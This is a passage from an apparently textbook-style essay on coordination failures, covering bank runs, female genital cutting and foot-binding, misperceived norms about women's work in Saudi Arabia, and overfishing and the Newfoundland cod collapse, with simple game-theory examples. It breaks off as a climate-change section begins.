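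The theory combines the two accounts of runs. Bad news about the bank triggers the run, but a bank just below the threshold would have survived if its depositors had not reacted to one another. Since panics don't strike at random under this theory, evidence that runs mostly hit weak banks doesn't refute it.

### Failed American banks since 1863

Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued in 1963 that runs had destroyed many solvent banks in the Great Depression. Friedman's best-known example was the Bank of United States, which failed in December 1930. He called it a "perfectly good bank". In *Bank Failures*, a review of the evidence, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) recount how later historians found that the bank had lent heavily against property in a falling market and used fraud to hide its weaknesses.

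Deciding whether panic or bad assets cause bank runs requires evidence from more than one bank. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses the balance sheets of about 37,000 American banks from 1863 to 2024, with a gap in the 1940s and 1950s. More than 5,000 of these banks failed, including 2,887 before 1935, when few depositors had any insurance. For those early years the data cover only national banks, which held about 45 to 80 per cent of the market, depending on the decade.

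They first asked whether published accounts could predict failure, since runs that start for no reason should be unpredictable. Before deposit insurance, an average bank had a 2.5 per cent chance of failing within three years, compared with 27 per cent for a bank among the worst 5 per cent for both insolvency risk and reliance on expensive borrowing. Given one bank that failed within a year and one that did not, their statistical model assigned the higher risk to the failed bank about 86 per cent of the time. It did equally well for failures that involved runs, defined as a fall in deposits of more than 7.5 per cent between the last published accounts and the failure.

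This is strong evidence against random panics as a common cause of failure. It doesn't separate insolvency from panic at a weak bank, because a threshold model also implies that most runs happen at weak banks. To separate them, Correia and colleagues looked at how much government-appointed receivers recovered from failed banks' assets, which was on average only 52 per cent of the stated value. If closing a bank destroyed no value, 81 per cent of the failed banks could not have paid their debts even without a run, and runs on solvent banks could explain fewer than 8 per cent of failures. If closure destroyed 10 per cent of the assets' value and also ended a business worth another 10 per cent, the share of failures that such runs could explain rises to 22 per cent.

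The estimate depends on how much value is lost when a bank closes, which nobody observed. In the Diamond and Dybvig model, the harm comes from ending good investments early, so assuming that closure destroys little value comes close to assuming that runs do little damage. Correia and colleagues assume fairly low losses because receivers needed a court's permission to sell assets and often held them for years to avoid bad prices. That seems reasonable, and even under the 22 per cent estimate, most failures had other causes. The Depression is a partial exception. More banks failed between 1930 and 1933 than their earlier condition would have predicted, and panic spreading between banks may have caused some of the excess.

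The database also leaves out most of the runs that banks survived, including those where a bank temporarily stopped payments and reopened without going into receivership. In their later review, Correia and colleagues report that their search of newspapers from 1863 to 1934 found over 4,000 runs, some of them on strong banks. Strong banks rarely failed afterwards. Some borrowed from other banks, some displayed truckloads of cash to reassure the crowd, and in severe runs they suspended payments until examiners could check their books. A suspension could still disrupt local business, so a run on a sound bank could be a harmful coordination failure even if the bank survived.

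Other research in the review suggests that expectations play a larger part. One team used individual depositors' records to estimate that worsening conditions drove two thirds of withdrawals in Greece in 2014 and 2015, and that depositors' reactions to one another drove the rest. During the Depression, the Atlanta branch of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, lent generously to troubled banks while the St. Louis branch did not, and fewer banks suspended payments in Atlanta's district. The loans would probably not have helped so much if all the troubled banks had been insolvent.

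Real depositors also seem less nervous than those in the models. Of the banks that failed before deposit insurance, more than a third had a predicted risk of over 40 per cent of failing within three years, measured in the year before they failed. The predictions used publicly available figures, yet many of these banks' depositors had stayed. Depositors who are slow to withdraw make a bank less vulnerable to panic. If 28 of the 80 patient depositors in the example never withdrew early, total withdrawals could not exceed 72, waiting would always pay more than withdrawing, and the run would no longer be an equilibrium.

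Deposit insurance has reduced withdrawals from failing banks. These banks lost an average of 14 per cent of their deposits just before closing from 1880 to 1934, but only about 2.5 per cent from 1993 to 2024. Today, insured deposits even flow into failing banks. Insurance therefore also stops runs on insolvent banks, so supervisors have to decide when to close them.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Regulators seized Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender, on 10 March 2023 after customers withdrew billions of dollars, according to CBS News' *Federal Reserve report blames Silicon Valley Bank execs — and itself*. Both accounts of runs partly fit this case. The bank relied heavily on uninsured deposits, whose owners could lose money if it failed. It had also suffered large losses on long-term securities, and Correia and colleagues judge that these losses pushed it towards insolvency.

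The losses came from rising interest rates. A ten-year bond that pays 2 a year on a price of 100 is worth only about 84 if new bonds start to pay 4. A bank that keeps the bond until it matures still gets 100 back, and can stay in business until then if its depositors accept low interest. If they withdraw their money, the bank may have to sell the bond at 84. The bank's solvency can then depend partly on whether its depositors stay, which makes it hard to say whether panic or bad assets came first.

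The Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" and also criticized its own supervisors for not acting forcefully enough. Mismanagement and weak supervision explain how the bank became vulnerable better than they explain why depositors left when they did. The review does not cover events after 8 March, including the bank's closure. Evidence on the run itself comes from Marco Cipriani, Thomas Eisenbach and Anna Kovner, who traced runs on 22 American banks that year. Correia and colleagues report that runs were more likely at banks that were short of capital or cash and had publicly traded shares, which fits a global game.

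The first of the three questions is whether there was an alternative that everyone preferred. There was one if the bank could have met its debts had its depositors stayed. In that case, the run was a coordination failure in the narrow sense, though it began with real losses. Otherwise, the run largely determined who would bear losses that already existed.

Even at a solvent bank, depositors who expected the others to stay had only a weak reason to stay themselves. In the Diamond and Dybvig example, a patient depositor loses 0.36 by leaving early, but a company that moves its account to another bank may lose little more than an afternoon's work. Suppose an uninsured depositor would lose 10 per cent by staying in a bank that fails, and 0.1 per cent by moving out of one that survives. Staying is worthwhile only if the depositor is about 99 per cent sure that the bank will survive. For a solvent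 bank, the answer to the second question is therefore a hesitant yes, which even slight doubt about the bank's survival would overturn.

Silicon Valley Bank's losses were real, and an accurate report of them gave depositors a reason to leave, so correct beliefs alone would not have ended the danger. The evidence places the bank among the weak banks that are predicted to suffer a run under a threshold model. It doesn't establish whether the bank would have survived without a run, since that depends on what its securities and its customers' loyalty would have been worth if the customers had stayed.

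## Female genital cutting: mutual expectations or private belief

Bank runs last days or weeks, but mutual expectations may also keep a harmful custom going for centuries. A much-discussed example is female genital cutting, the removal or injury of part of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. It has no documented health benefits and can cause infection, infertility and fatal complications in childbirth. One explanation is that loving parents do it because they expect nobody to marry an uncut daughter. Another is that they value cutting itself because of their beliefs about religion, health or femininity. If marriage is the reason, families could stop together even though none can stop alone, but bringing them together may achieve little if the reason is private belief.

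### The comparison with foot-binding

*Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie 1996) argued for the marriage explanation by comparing cutting with Chinese foot-binding. Infibulation is the most severe form of cutting and leaves only a small opening. Foot-binding crippled women for about a thousand years. Some Chinese thought it useless but still bound their daughters' feet so that the girls could marry well. Imperial bans in 1665 and 1847 failed, but the custom later collapsed. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the share of women with bound feet was 99 per cent in 1889, 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919.

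Mackie explains why foot-binding lasted so long and ended so suddenly by treating it as a convention. Each family binds because the others do, so criticism alone changes nothing. Once enough families stop, the rest have no reason to continue. He thinks foot-binding and female genital cutting both began in a conflict of interest, as ways for emperors and slave owners to control the women they kept. Ordinary families copied them to marry their daughters to men of higher status. By the time everyone followed the custom, he argues, even most men would have been better off without it, because it damaged their wives' health and fertility.

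### A tipping point

In *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, Efferson, Vogt and colleagues set out a simple version of this argument before testing it. In this version, some families cut their daughters and want cut wives for their sons, while others want neither. Families meet at random, and a marriage succeeds only if both follow the same practice. A successful marriage benefits each family by b. Cutting harms a family by c, which includes the daughter's pain and the danger to her life.

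Suppose b is 5, c is 1, and x is the share of families who cut. A family that cuts gets 5x − 1 on average, and a family that doesn't cut gets 5(1 − x).

| Share of families who cut | Payoff from cutting | Payoff from not cutting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 0 |
| 80% | 3 | 1 |
| 60% | 2 | 2 |
| 40% | 1 | 3 |
| 0% | −1 | 5 |

If everyone cuts, a family that stops alone lowers its payoff from 4 to 0. If nobody cuts, every family gets 5 and none wants to start. Both are equilibria, and the game is a stag hunt. The tipping point is where 60 per cent of families cut, or (b + c)/2b in general. If more than 40 per cent stop together, the others gain by stopping too, and cutting dies out.

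If the first 41 per cent of families stop but go on meeting partners at random, each of them still gets a payoff of only about 2, half of what it had before. They gain only if others follow or if they can marry among themselves. Missionaries in China made the second possible in 1874 by founding a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons provided husbands for the daughters, so a group with enough eligible children could benefit well before the whole marriage market tipped. A later Chinese society, based in Shanghai, reached 300,000 members.

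The promise about sons also removed the temptation to resume footbinding. If men had still preferred bound feet after natural feet became common, each family could have gained an advantage by binding its daughters' feet again, and the families would have been in a prisoner's dilemma.

Education can make the tipping point easier to reach. If families learn about the dangers and rate the harm of cutting at 2 instead of 1, only 30 per cent have to stop. But a family that stops alone still gets 0, compared with 3 for cutting, so behaviour may not change until a group stops together. Mackie therefore advises reformers to measure progress by attitudes rather than behaviour.

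Mackie recommended pledge associations for Africa. In a later chapter, he recounts learning in 1998 that villages in Senegal, starting with Malicounda, had come up with the same idea without knowing of his work. Development agencies adopted the approach widely. Their staff typically spend months persuading families in a community, then hold a festival where those families publicly declare that they will stop cutting. The organizers hope everyone else will see that uncut girls can now find husbands.

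### How good the early evidence was

Mackie's evidence that cutting is a convention includes a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students. Among the women, 60 per cent thought the practice should end, but 66 per cent planned to have it done to their daughters. Among the men, the figures were 58 and 50 per cent. Mackie calls this a "sure sign" of a bad convention and quotes the survey's author, Raqiya Abdalla: "No one dares to be the first to abandon it."

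That overstates what the survey can show. The percentages show only that at least about a quarter of the women and 8 per cent of the men held both views. People in a prisoner's dilemma would also want everyone to stop while planning to continue themselves.

The anthropologist Hill Gates explained the decline of foot-binding in China differently. She surveyed women about the practice and found that almost none remembered hearing the reformers' message. Binding had been more common where girls did work they could do with bound feet, such as making textiles at home, and she argued that it declined when cheap factory goods displaced that work. Mackie replied that the reformers may have influenced rural families indirectly, and that the two accounts are compatible. They could be, since a family that needs its daughters to do heavier work gains more from natural feet, and so may abandon binding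 when fewer other families have done so. But if Gates is right, pledges did less to end foot-binding than Mackie claimed.

### Forty-five communities in Sudan

The convention theory predicts that nearly everyone in a community will cut or nearly no one will, because a mix of the two is unstable in the model. Communities ranked by cutting rate should therefore show a gap between a low group and a high group. Efferson's team looked for this gap in the Sudanese state of Gezira and reported the results in *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm* (*Science*, 2015).

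Parents may not answer truthfully when an outsider asks about cutting, so the researchers used other evidence. Girls in Gezira are usually cut before they start school at six, often in the summer holiday just before. Families almost always put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut, and at no other time when she is young, and traces stay on her toenails for several weeks. In June and July 2013, photographers took pictures of the feet of nearly all the girls starting school in 45 communities, about 2,300 girls. Doctors at the girls' routine medical examinations also asked them whether they had been "purified", the local word for cutting, and when.

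One community had an estimated cutting rate of 100 per cent. The other 44 had rates between 0 and 100 per cent, with no gap in the ranking. The researchers compared a statistical model that sorted communities into two types, high-cutting and low-cutting, with one that gave each community its own rate. The model with separate rates fitted far better, even after a penalty for its extra complexity.

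A community could still have a mixed rate if it contained two separate marriage circles, one that cuts and one that doesn't. The researchers therefore asked 2,458 adults whether their families would refuse a marriage because of the other family's cutting practices. In every community some said yes and some said no. The researchers then extended their model so that families could choose whether to insist on a match and could form separate marriage circles, and found that a mixture was still unstable.

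They also gave 2,260 adults an implicit association test, which measures how readily people link cut or uncut girls with positive or negative words. If two opposing norms coexisted, the scores should have formed two clusters, wherever the boundaries of the marriage circles lay. Instead, the scores formed a single cluster centred close to neutral. The test seemed to measure something relevant, because communities that associated cut girls with positive words tended to have higher cutting rates.

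### Replies and mixed motives

A defender of the convention theory could object that the girls in the study may have been too young. Mackie wrote that most girls who undergo cutting seem to be about eight. If many families in Gezira waited until after their daughters started school, the study would have counted those girls as uncut, and a nearly universal custom could have looked mixed. The researchers say that local families usually have their daughters cut earlier. The attitude test, which does not depend on the girls' ages, also found no sign of two norms.

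Another possible reply, that the communities were in the middle of abandoning the practice, is unlikely to be right. The theory itself predicts that change will be fast once it begins, so it would be odd to find 44 out of 45 communities partway through at the same time.

The convention theory does better if families have different motives. Suppose that 30 per cent of families in a village cut out of conviction, 30 per cent never cut, and 40 per cent do whatever makes marriage easier. With the tipping point at 60 per cent, the village has two equilibria. If the flexible families cut, the rate is 70 per cent and they have reason to continue; if they do not, it is 30 per cent and they have no reason to start. A pledge could move the village from 70 to 30 per cent, but not to zero. In another village, where 65 per cent cut out of conviction, the flexible families would always cut and a pledge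 would achieve nothing. A region whose villages differ in this way could have cutting rates at almost every level, with no gap, even though neighbours influence many families.

The Sudan data are therefore strong evidence against the idea that whole communities are trapped in a bad equilibrium, but much weaker evidence against the idea that some families are. Efferson and colleagues acknowledge this, stressing that they have not shown marriage prospects to be irrelevant, since some people in every community said that a match mattered to them.

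Mackie had already allowed for exceptions. In an email reproduced in *Gerry Mackie's Response* (Darwinian Conservatism, 2009), he called Sierra Leone an outlier to his generalizations, because cutting there is central to the religious life of women's secret societies. He noted that the anthropologist Fuambai Ahmadu had chosen the procedure as an adult, partly because her family and group had treated her like a child. The pressure on her came from her own community and had little to do with finding a husband. Later versions of the theory cover such pressures. A 2009 UNICEF paper describes cutting as a social norm that communities uphold through rewards and punishments. *Social norm coordination and readiness to change female genital cutting* (Wander and Shell-Duncan, 2020), a study of Senegal and the Gambia, likewise describes the coordination theory in terms of the heavy social penalties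 that uncut women face. This version is more realistic but harder to test, because researchers have to find out whose opinion matters to each family.

Efferson's group later tried an approach that starts from disagreement within families. In *The Seduction of Applied Conformity*, Efferson, Vogt and Fehr report an experiment in which 7,729 people in 122 Sudanese communities watched one of four 90-minute films about an extended family. The control film had only the main plot of love and intrigue. The other three added arguments between relatives about cutting. One film covered values (health, religion and femininity), one covered marriage prospects, and one covered both. A week later, the combined film had improved attitudes towards uncut girls by about 0.11 points more than the control film, on a scale from −2 to 2. The marriage film had a smaller effect of borderline statistical significance,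 and the effect of the values film was too small to distinguish from zero. This fits the view that families have both kinds of motive, though the effect was modest and the experiment measured attitudes, not whether anyone stopped cutting.

### Saudi men who misjudge one another

People can also act against a view that most of them privately hold, because they wrongly think that most others hold the opposite view. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, looked for it among married men in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final say on whether their wives take a job.

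Researchers recruited 500 men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30 men from the same area. The average participant knew 15 of the others in his session. In an anonymous survey, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many others in their session had agreed, with a prize for the best guess. The average guess was 63 per cent, and 72 per cent of the men guessed too low.

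The researchers showed a random half of the men the true figures for their session. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who saw the figures, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of the men who didn't see them. The increase came from men who had underestimated the others' support, though the difference in the increase between them and the remaining men was not statistically significant.

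Three to five months later, the researchers reached about three quarters of the men by phone. Among those who had seen the figures, 16 per cent said their wives had since applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the others. The share whose wives had interviewed for one was 6 per cent in the first group and 1 per cent in the second. The share whose wives were working outside the home was 9 per cent compared with 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

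A national survey of about 1,500 married men found a similar pattern, with 82 per cent in favour of women being allowed to work outside the home. To check whether men were giving the respectable answer, the researchers asked some of them only how many statements on a list they agreed with, so that nobody had to reveal a view on women's work. This method gave an estimate of 80 per cent. In a separate experiment, a survey company offered 291 women a day's work, either by phone from home or in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. Among women whom the recruiter first told about the national result, 33 per cent chose the malls, compared with 18 per cent of the others.

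A man can agree that women should be allowed to work without wanting his own wife to do so. Even among the men who saw the true figures, two thirds preferred the gift card. A later survey of students at King Saud University, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women working, but found markedly different patterns on questions about how women's jobs affect the family. Misjudging other people's opinions seems to be one of several obstacles to women working.

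### Between ignorance and coordination

A man can be wrong about how many of his neighbours disapprove of women working. Suppose he values his wife's working at 1.5 and expects to lose 5 times the share of neighbours who disapprove. If he thinks 37 per cent disapprove, he expects to lose 1.85 and opposes her working. If he learns that only 13 per cent do, he expects to lose 0.65 and supports it. He can change his decision without waiting for anyone else to change theirs, so this is an information failure.

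The case is different if neighbours who privately approve would still gossip about him because they think everyone expects them to. Knowing their real opinions would not protect him. The neighbours would also have to learn one another's opinions and trust one another to stop gossiping. This situation is a coordination failure, and it calls for announcing those opinions publicly rather than privately.

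The Saudi experiment comes close to the test proposed for the farming village, in which each household learns the facts in private. Half the men in the room read the figures on their own phones, and the other half weren't shown them. Some of those who read the figures changed their behaviour even though they had learned them privately, which suggests that much of the problem was simply a mistaken belief. Coordination may still have played a part, because the men may have expected the news to spread. People can also stay mistaken because they don't discuss the subject. In another survey, men who discussed it very often with friends and relatives underestimated support by only about 4 percentage points, while those who very rarely did so were off by about 40.

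### Three questions and the choice of remedy

| | Alternative everyone prefers? | Each complies if all expect it? | Correct beliefs enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting for the sake of marriage | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cutting out of conviction | Not in the parents' view | No | Only if the conviction rests on a factual error |
| Saudi men misjudging their neighbours | Most do | Most would | Partly |

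The girl has no say in the decision. In the model, her suffering is part of what the family loses by cutting, and under either explanation she would be better off uncut, as long as she could still marry. Parents who think their religion requires cutting would still see abandoning it as a loss. Their objection doesn't justify the practice, but the table includes it because it affects whether a policy will work.

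Some beliefs that support cutting rest on factual errors. Mackie reports that some groups in Nigeria believe a baby will die if its head touches the clitoris during birth. He calls this a belief trap, because no mother would risk her child to test it. A family that could see healthy children born to uncut women elsewhere would not have to take that risk, and might stop cutting unless marriage also depended on it.

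Public pledges to stop cutting can fail if families cut out of private belief rather than because they expect others to. Suppose organizers think a village will abandon cutting once 40 per cent of its families pledge to stop. If they persuade 45 per cent to attend a declaration, they will think they have succeeded. But nothing will change if those families never intended to cut their daughters and the rest cut out of conviction. In a University of Zurich news release, Sonja Vogt warns that declarations may simply attract families who were already inclined to stop. Organizers who follow advice to judge progress by attitudes could then miss the failure for years. The Sudan study doesn't show that this has happened, because it didn't test any interventions, as Efferson told the journalist Rasha Dewedar.

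The opposite mistake is to treat a real convention as a matter of private belief. Health workers might convince every family in a village that cutting is harmful and see no change, because each family still fears for its daughter's marriage prospects. Publishing people's real opinions, which helped in Riyadh, would work in such a village because it would reveal that everyone wants to stop. It would do much less in Gezira, where the average attitude was close to neutral and families would learn that their neighbours disagree.

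## Overfishing: harm that continues when everyone understands it

Some of the men in Riyadh changed their behaviour once they learned what their neighbours thought, but fishing crews can know exactly what overfishing does, agree that it is ruining them, and still have a reason to overfish. A crew that takes extra fish keeps all the money from selling them, while everyone who fishes there shares the loss.

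Suppose ten boats share a bay, and each owner decides whether to make one extra trip a season. The trip earns its owner 10 but costs the other nine owners 15 in total, or about 1.67 each, because it leaves them fewer fish to catch.

| Other boats that make the trip | Payoff from going | Payoff from staying in port |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | −5 |
| 6 | 0 | −10 |
| 9 | −5 | −15 |

In every row, an owner does 10 better by going than by staying, so all ten go and each ends at −5. If all had stayed in port, each would have ended at 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players.

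Suppose a biologist gives every owner this table and they all believe it. Each owner still gains 10 by going out, whether sure that the others will stay in port or sure that they will go. Perfect knowledge and shared expectations therefore don't change an owner's best choice. Acting as a group helps less than it did in Palanpur, where four farmers who sowed early together had no reason to go back to sowing late. If eight owners stayed in port together, each would lose 3.33 instead of 5, but each would still gain 10 by leaving the group.

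### Gordon, Hardin and the open sea

Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that most of what people call depletion or overexploitation comes from the fact that fisheries yield no economic rent, meaning income beyond the cost of boats, fuel and labour. Suppose that when n boats work a fishing ground, each catches fish worth 30 − n and costs 10 to run. Ten boats would each make a profit of 10, or 100 in total, which is the highest possible total. But an eleventh boat would still make a profit of 9 for its owner, so it joins, and others follow until there are twenty boats and none makes a profit. An owner of the ground would stop at ten, but nobody can turn boats away from the open sea.

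Garrett Hardin made the problem famous in 1968 as "the tragedy of the commons", using the example of herders who each add animals to a shared pasture. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out that the idea was not new and that Hardin credited lectures William Forster Lloyd gave in the 1830s. Karpoff (2021) considers Hardin's version conceptually flawed. Hardin blamed free choice in a world of limited capacity and emphasized coercion as the remedy. Gordon and other economists had already analysed the problem as one of property rights.

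Even the term "common property" can be misleading. Siegfried Ciriacy-Wantrup and Richard Bishop objected that economists used it to mean unrestricted access, although institutions based on common property had managed natural resources well since prehistoric times. A village that jointly owns a bay and limits who fishes there has common property. One would expect Gordon's twenty boats in a bay that anyone may enter.

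### What changes when the owners meet every season

Owners who fish the same bay year after year can make their restraint depend on what the others did before. Suppose all ten stay in port until somebody makes an extra trip, after which everyone goes every season for good. Let d be the value an owner puts on a payoff next season, as a fraction of the same payoff now. Breaking the agreement earns 10 at once and costs 5 in every later season, which is worth 5d/(1 − d) today. Restraint holds if

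5d/(1 − d) ≥ 10, that is, d ≥ 2/3.

An owner who values next season at 90 per cent of this one would lose 45 later to gain 10 now. An owner who values it at half would lose only 5, so makes the trip. If even one owner does this, perhaps because of a loan due by autumn, everybody's restraint ends.

Overfishing remains an equilibrium however patient the owners are. If the others will fish every season whatever happens, an owner who stays in port loses 10 each time and gets nothing for it. When d is at least two thirds, restraint is also an equilibrium, and it is better for everyone, so a fishery that is a cooperation problem in a single season becomes a coordination problem over many.

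Trust now matters, as it does in a stag hunt. An owner can stay in port until someone breaks the agreement, or go out every season from the start. Staying in port is the better choice only if the chance that all nine others will do the same is at least 2(1 − d)/d. That threshold is 22 per cent when d is 0.9, 50 per cent when d is 0.8, and 100 per cent when d is exactly two thirds. If the others decide independently, a 50 per cent chance that all nine will stay means being about 93 per cent sure of each of them.

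The owners must also be able to see what the others did. If they detect only half of all extra trips, breaking the agreement is less risky, and d has to be at least 0.8 for restraint to hold. There must also be no final season that everyone can foresee. In a known last season, nobody has later seasons to protect, so everyone makes the extra trip. Owners then have nothing to lose by making it in the season before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier season, back to the first.

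Repetition also creates room for a new dispute, because owners who all want to end overfishing can disagree about who should stop. Suppose one owner, perhaps from the bay's oldest family, makes the extra trip every season while the other nine stay in port. The nine lose 1.67 a season instead of 5, and tolerating the arrangement is an equilibrium if d is at least three quarters. The favoured owner gets 10 a season and prefers this to everybody staying in port.

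The example also keeps the payoffs the same every season, although a real catch leaves fewer fish to breed. Copeland and Taylor, in *Trade tragedy and the commons*, use a dynamic model because they think the key externality in industries like fishing arises over time. If fishers take too long to learn to trust one another, there may be few fish left to share.

### Communities that govern themselves

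The political scientist Elinor Ostrom's 2009 Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, describes experiments in which isolated, anonymous people took too much from a shared resource. Letting them talk reduced the overuse and raised their joint earnings, contrary to what game theory predicted. Talk also helps in the minimum-effort game, but there a player who believes the others' promises earns most by keeping their own. In the experiments Ostrom describes, a player could earn more by breaking a promise, so the success of talk is more surprising. Presumably many players cared about keeping their word, or about what the others thought of them. If people care enough about such things, a situation that looks like a prisoner's dilemma when only money is counted may be a stag hunt when everything they value is counted.

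Ostrom also cites large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and of forests around the world. These studies challenge the assumption that governments always protect resources better than the people who use them.

*Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* lists what lasting arrangements had in common. The first condition is clear boundaries around both the resource and the group entitled to use it. Without them, ten owners who limited their catch would attract an eleventh boat. The second is that the amount users may take suits local conditions and is proportional to what they contribute. The third is that most of the people affected by the rules can help change them, so the owners have a way to decide who stays in port. The fourth is that people who are at least partly accountable to the users monitor both the resource and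 its users.

Ostrom lists eight conditions in all. The others are penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences, inexpensive ways to resolve disputes, a government that lets users organize, and, for larger systems, several layers of organization. Small penalties are more practical than the threat in the ten-boat example, where a single extra trip, or a false report of one, would end restraint for good. But they must still be large enough to deter extra trips. If inspectors catch one extra trip in four, a fine of 40 is just enough to cancel the expected gain of 10.

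Neighbours who fish the same bay can often meet these conditions, but fleets from different ports or countries find it much harder when the fish they catch travel hundreds of kilometres.

### Catch shares

Many governments set a limit on the total catch and close the season when the fleet reaches it. Each crew then has a reason to catch as much as possible before the others do. Catch shares are meant to stop this race by giving each fisher, community or cooperative a fixed share of the total. Owners can often sell their shares, which become more valuable as the fish recover.

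Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, analysed data from 1950 to 2003 on 11,135 fisheries, of which 121 had adopted catch shares by 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch was below a tenth of its highest catch so far. About 27 per cent of the world's fisheries had collapsed by this definition in 2003, but the rate among those with catch shares was about half as high.

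Governments may have introduced catch shares mainly where fisheries were already healthier. Costello and his colleagues therefore compared similar fisheries, matching them by ecosystem, genus or species. A difference of about 7 percentage points remained. Collapses also rose by about half a percentage point a year in fisheries without catch shares, and each further year with catch shares roughly cancelled that rise. They estimate that if every fishery had switched in 1970, only 9 per cent would have been in collapse by 2003. This estimate is the least secure of the figures, because it assumes that what happened in 121 fisheries, many in countries such as Iceland and New Zealand, would have happened everywhere.

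The study used catches to measure collapse because nobody had worldwide data on fish stocks. A catch can also fall because regulators are protecting the fish, so the measure may count too many collapses, and the paper calls its test conservative for this reason. A more serious problem is that a catch share is a share of a scientifically set limit, while the comparison group includes fisheries with no such limit, so some of the benefit may come from the limit rather than from dividing it into shares.

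Later studies support some of these findings and challenge others. Even if a fixed share of the catch removes a crew's reason to race, someone must still set the total limit low enough to protect the fish, and enforce it. An owner with a tenth of the total catch bears only about a tenth of the damage from their own cheating.

Critics also dispute the need to give fishers something like property. In the ten-boat example, a charge of 15 for each extra trip would also keep every boat in port. The choice between shares and charges is partly a distributive conflict, because valuable shares usually go to people who already fish, and newcomers must then buy them.

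### The collapse of Newfoundland cod

People fished the northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador for about five centuries before the stock collapsed. *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada* (Schijns, Froese and colleagues, 2021) describes how European factory trawlers arrived after the Second World War and catches peaked in the 1960s, then plummeted. Up to this point the case fits Gordon's account, because many fleets fished the cod and nobody could keep them out. In 1977 Canada declared an exclusion zone that removed most of the foreign boats. One government now controlled nearly all the fishing, but it subsidized a new Canadian fleet, and the overfishing continued. From 1982 to 1989 the fishery landed between 230,000 and 266,000 tonnes a year. The government closed it in 1992, expecting the closure to last two years. According to Canadian Affairs' *As Northern cod stocks rebound,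 Newfoundlanders are expressing cautious optimism* (2026), 30,000 people lost their jobs and the moratorium did not fully end until 2024.

Government scientists had overestimated how many cod there were. Suppose managers intend to let the fleet take a fifth of the stock. If they believe there are a million tonnes of fish when there are only half a million, they will set a quota of 200,000 tonnes, and a fleet that catches exactly its quota will take two fifths of the stock.

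A common explanation for the error is that scientists relied too much on commercial catch rates. Crews look for places where fish gather, so an hour's trawling can bring in nearly as much as before even when the population has shrunk. This explanation is plausible, but *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?* cautions that researchers had not checked all the supposed lessons of the collapse against the available data.

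If the cod had died of natural causes, neither the quotas nor the fleet would be to blame. The biologists who assessed the stock initially concluded that natural mortality had risen. Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse of northern cod?*, point out that this conclusion assumed that survey errors for fish of different ages were independent. They may not be, since a survey ship that misses a shoal misses fish of several ages at once. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman, in *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, studied six Canadian cod populations that had collapsed by 1993. They found no sign that fewer young fish had been joining these populations, although their method would almost certainly have detected an overall fall of 20 per cent. *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic*, by the same researchers, covers 20 stocks and reports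 very high mortality from fishing in the years before collapse.

Overfishing is the best-supported cause of the northern cod's decline, though perhaps not the only one. Offshore surveys kept finding fewer cod after the fishery closed, and Schijns and colleagues note that water temperature and a shortage of prey may have slowed the recovery.

The cod fishery suffered from both inaccurate estimates and poor incentives, and fixing only one would probably have left the cod in danger. Accurate estimates would have removed an honest reason for setting quotas too high, but a minister who cut quotas would still have put people out of work immediately for a benefit that came years later. Probe International's *Unnatural Disaster* (2000), a polemic by an advocacy group, argues that politics destroyed the fishery and that the collapse was avoidable. It also cites an official audit which found that 83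 per cent of Newfoundland's fishermen had not finished secondary school. People with few other ways to earn a living have good reason to press for this year's catch, and uncertain science makes it easier for a government to agree. Better incentives without better estimates would not have been enough either, because even a fleet that kept to its quota would have taken too many fish.

In June 2026 the Canadian government raised the northern cod quota from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) puts the stock in the "healthy zone" for the first time since the moratorium, and the total harvest rate at 12 per cent. Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026) accuses the department of shifting its benchmarks and overstating the recovery, and says that foreign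 fleets and recreational fishing will bring the total catch above 65,000 tonnes. Rebecca Schijns, now a scientist at this conservation charity, led a 2021 study in which she warned that people who judge a stock against its recent past, when it was already depleted, will set quotas too high. Part of the disagreement is therefore about which past to use as the standard, and more fish surveys will not settle that.

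### Three answers for one fishery

| | Alternative everyone prefers? | Each complies if all expect it? | Correct beliefs enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten boats, one season | Yes | No | No |
| Ten boats, many seasons, d at least 2/3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Newfoundland cod before 1992 | Only with compensation | Not without enforcement | No, but necessary |

The answer to the first question is qualified for cod fishing because the ten-boat example leaves out the cost of letting the fish recover. The owners in that example could stop overfishing without anyone losing money. By the late 1980s, saving the cod required deep cuts in the catch, and a fisherman close to retirement might never have seen the benefit. He would have lost money from the cuts unless somebody paid him to accept them.

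## Climate change: free riding, a threshold, or conflict over who pays

A country that cuts its greenhouse gas emissions pays for the cuts itself, while the whole world shares the benefit. In the most common account of climate inaction, governments are therefore like the ten boat owners, each of whom gained by making the extra trip whatever the others did. In a second account, a known threshold for disaster would make the problem more like a stag hunt. In a third, the main obstacle is conflict within countries between people who would gain from climate policy and people who would lose, such as coal mine owners.

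### Treaties that have to enforce themselves

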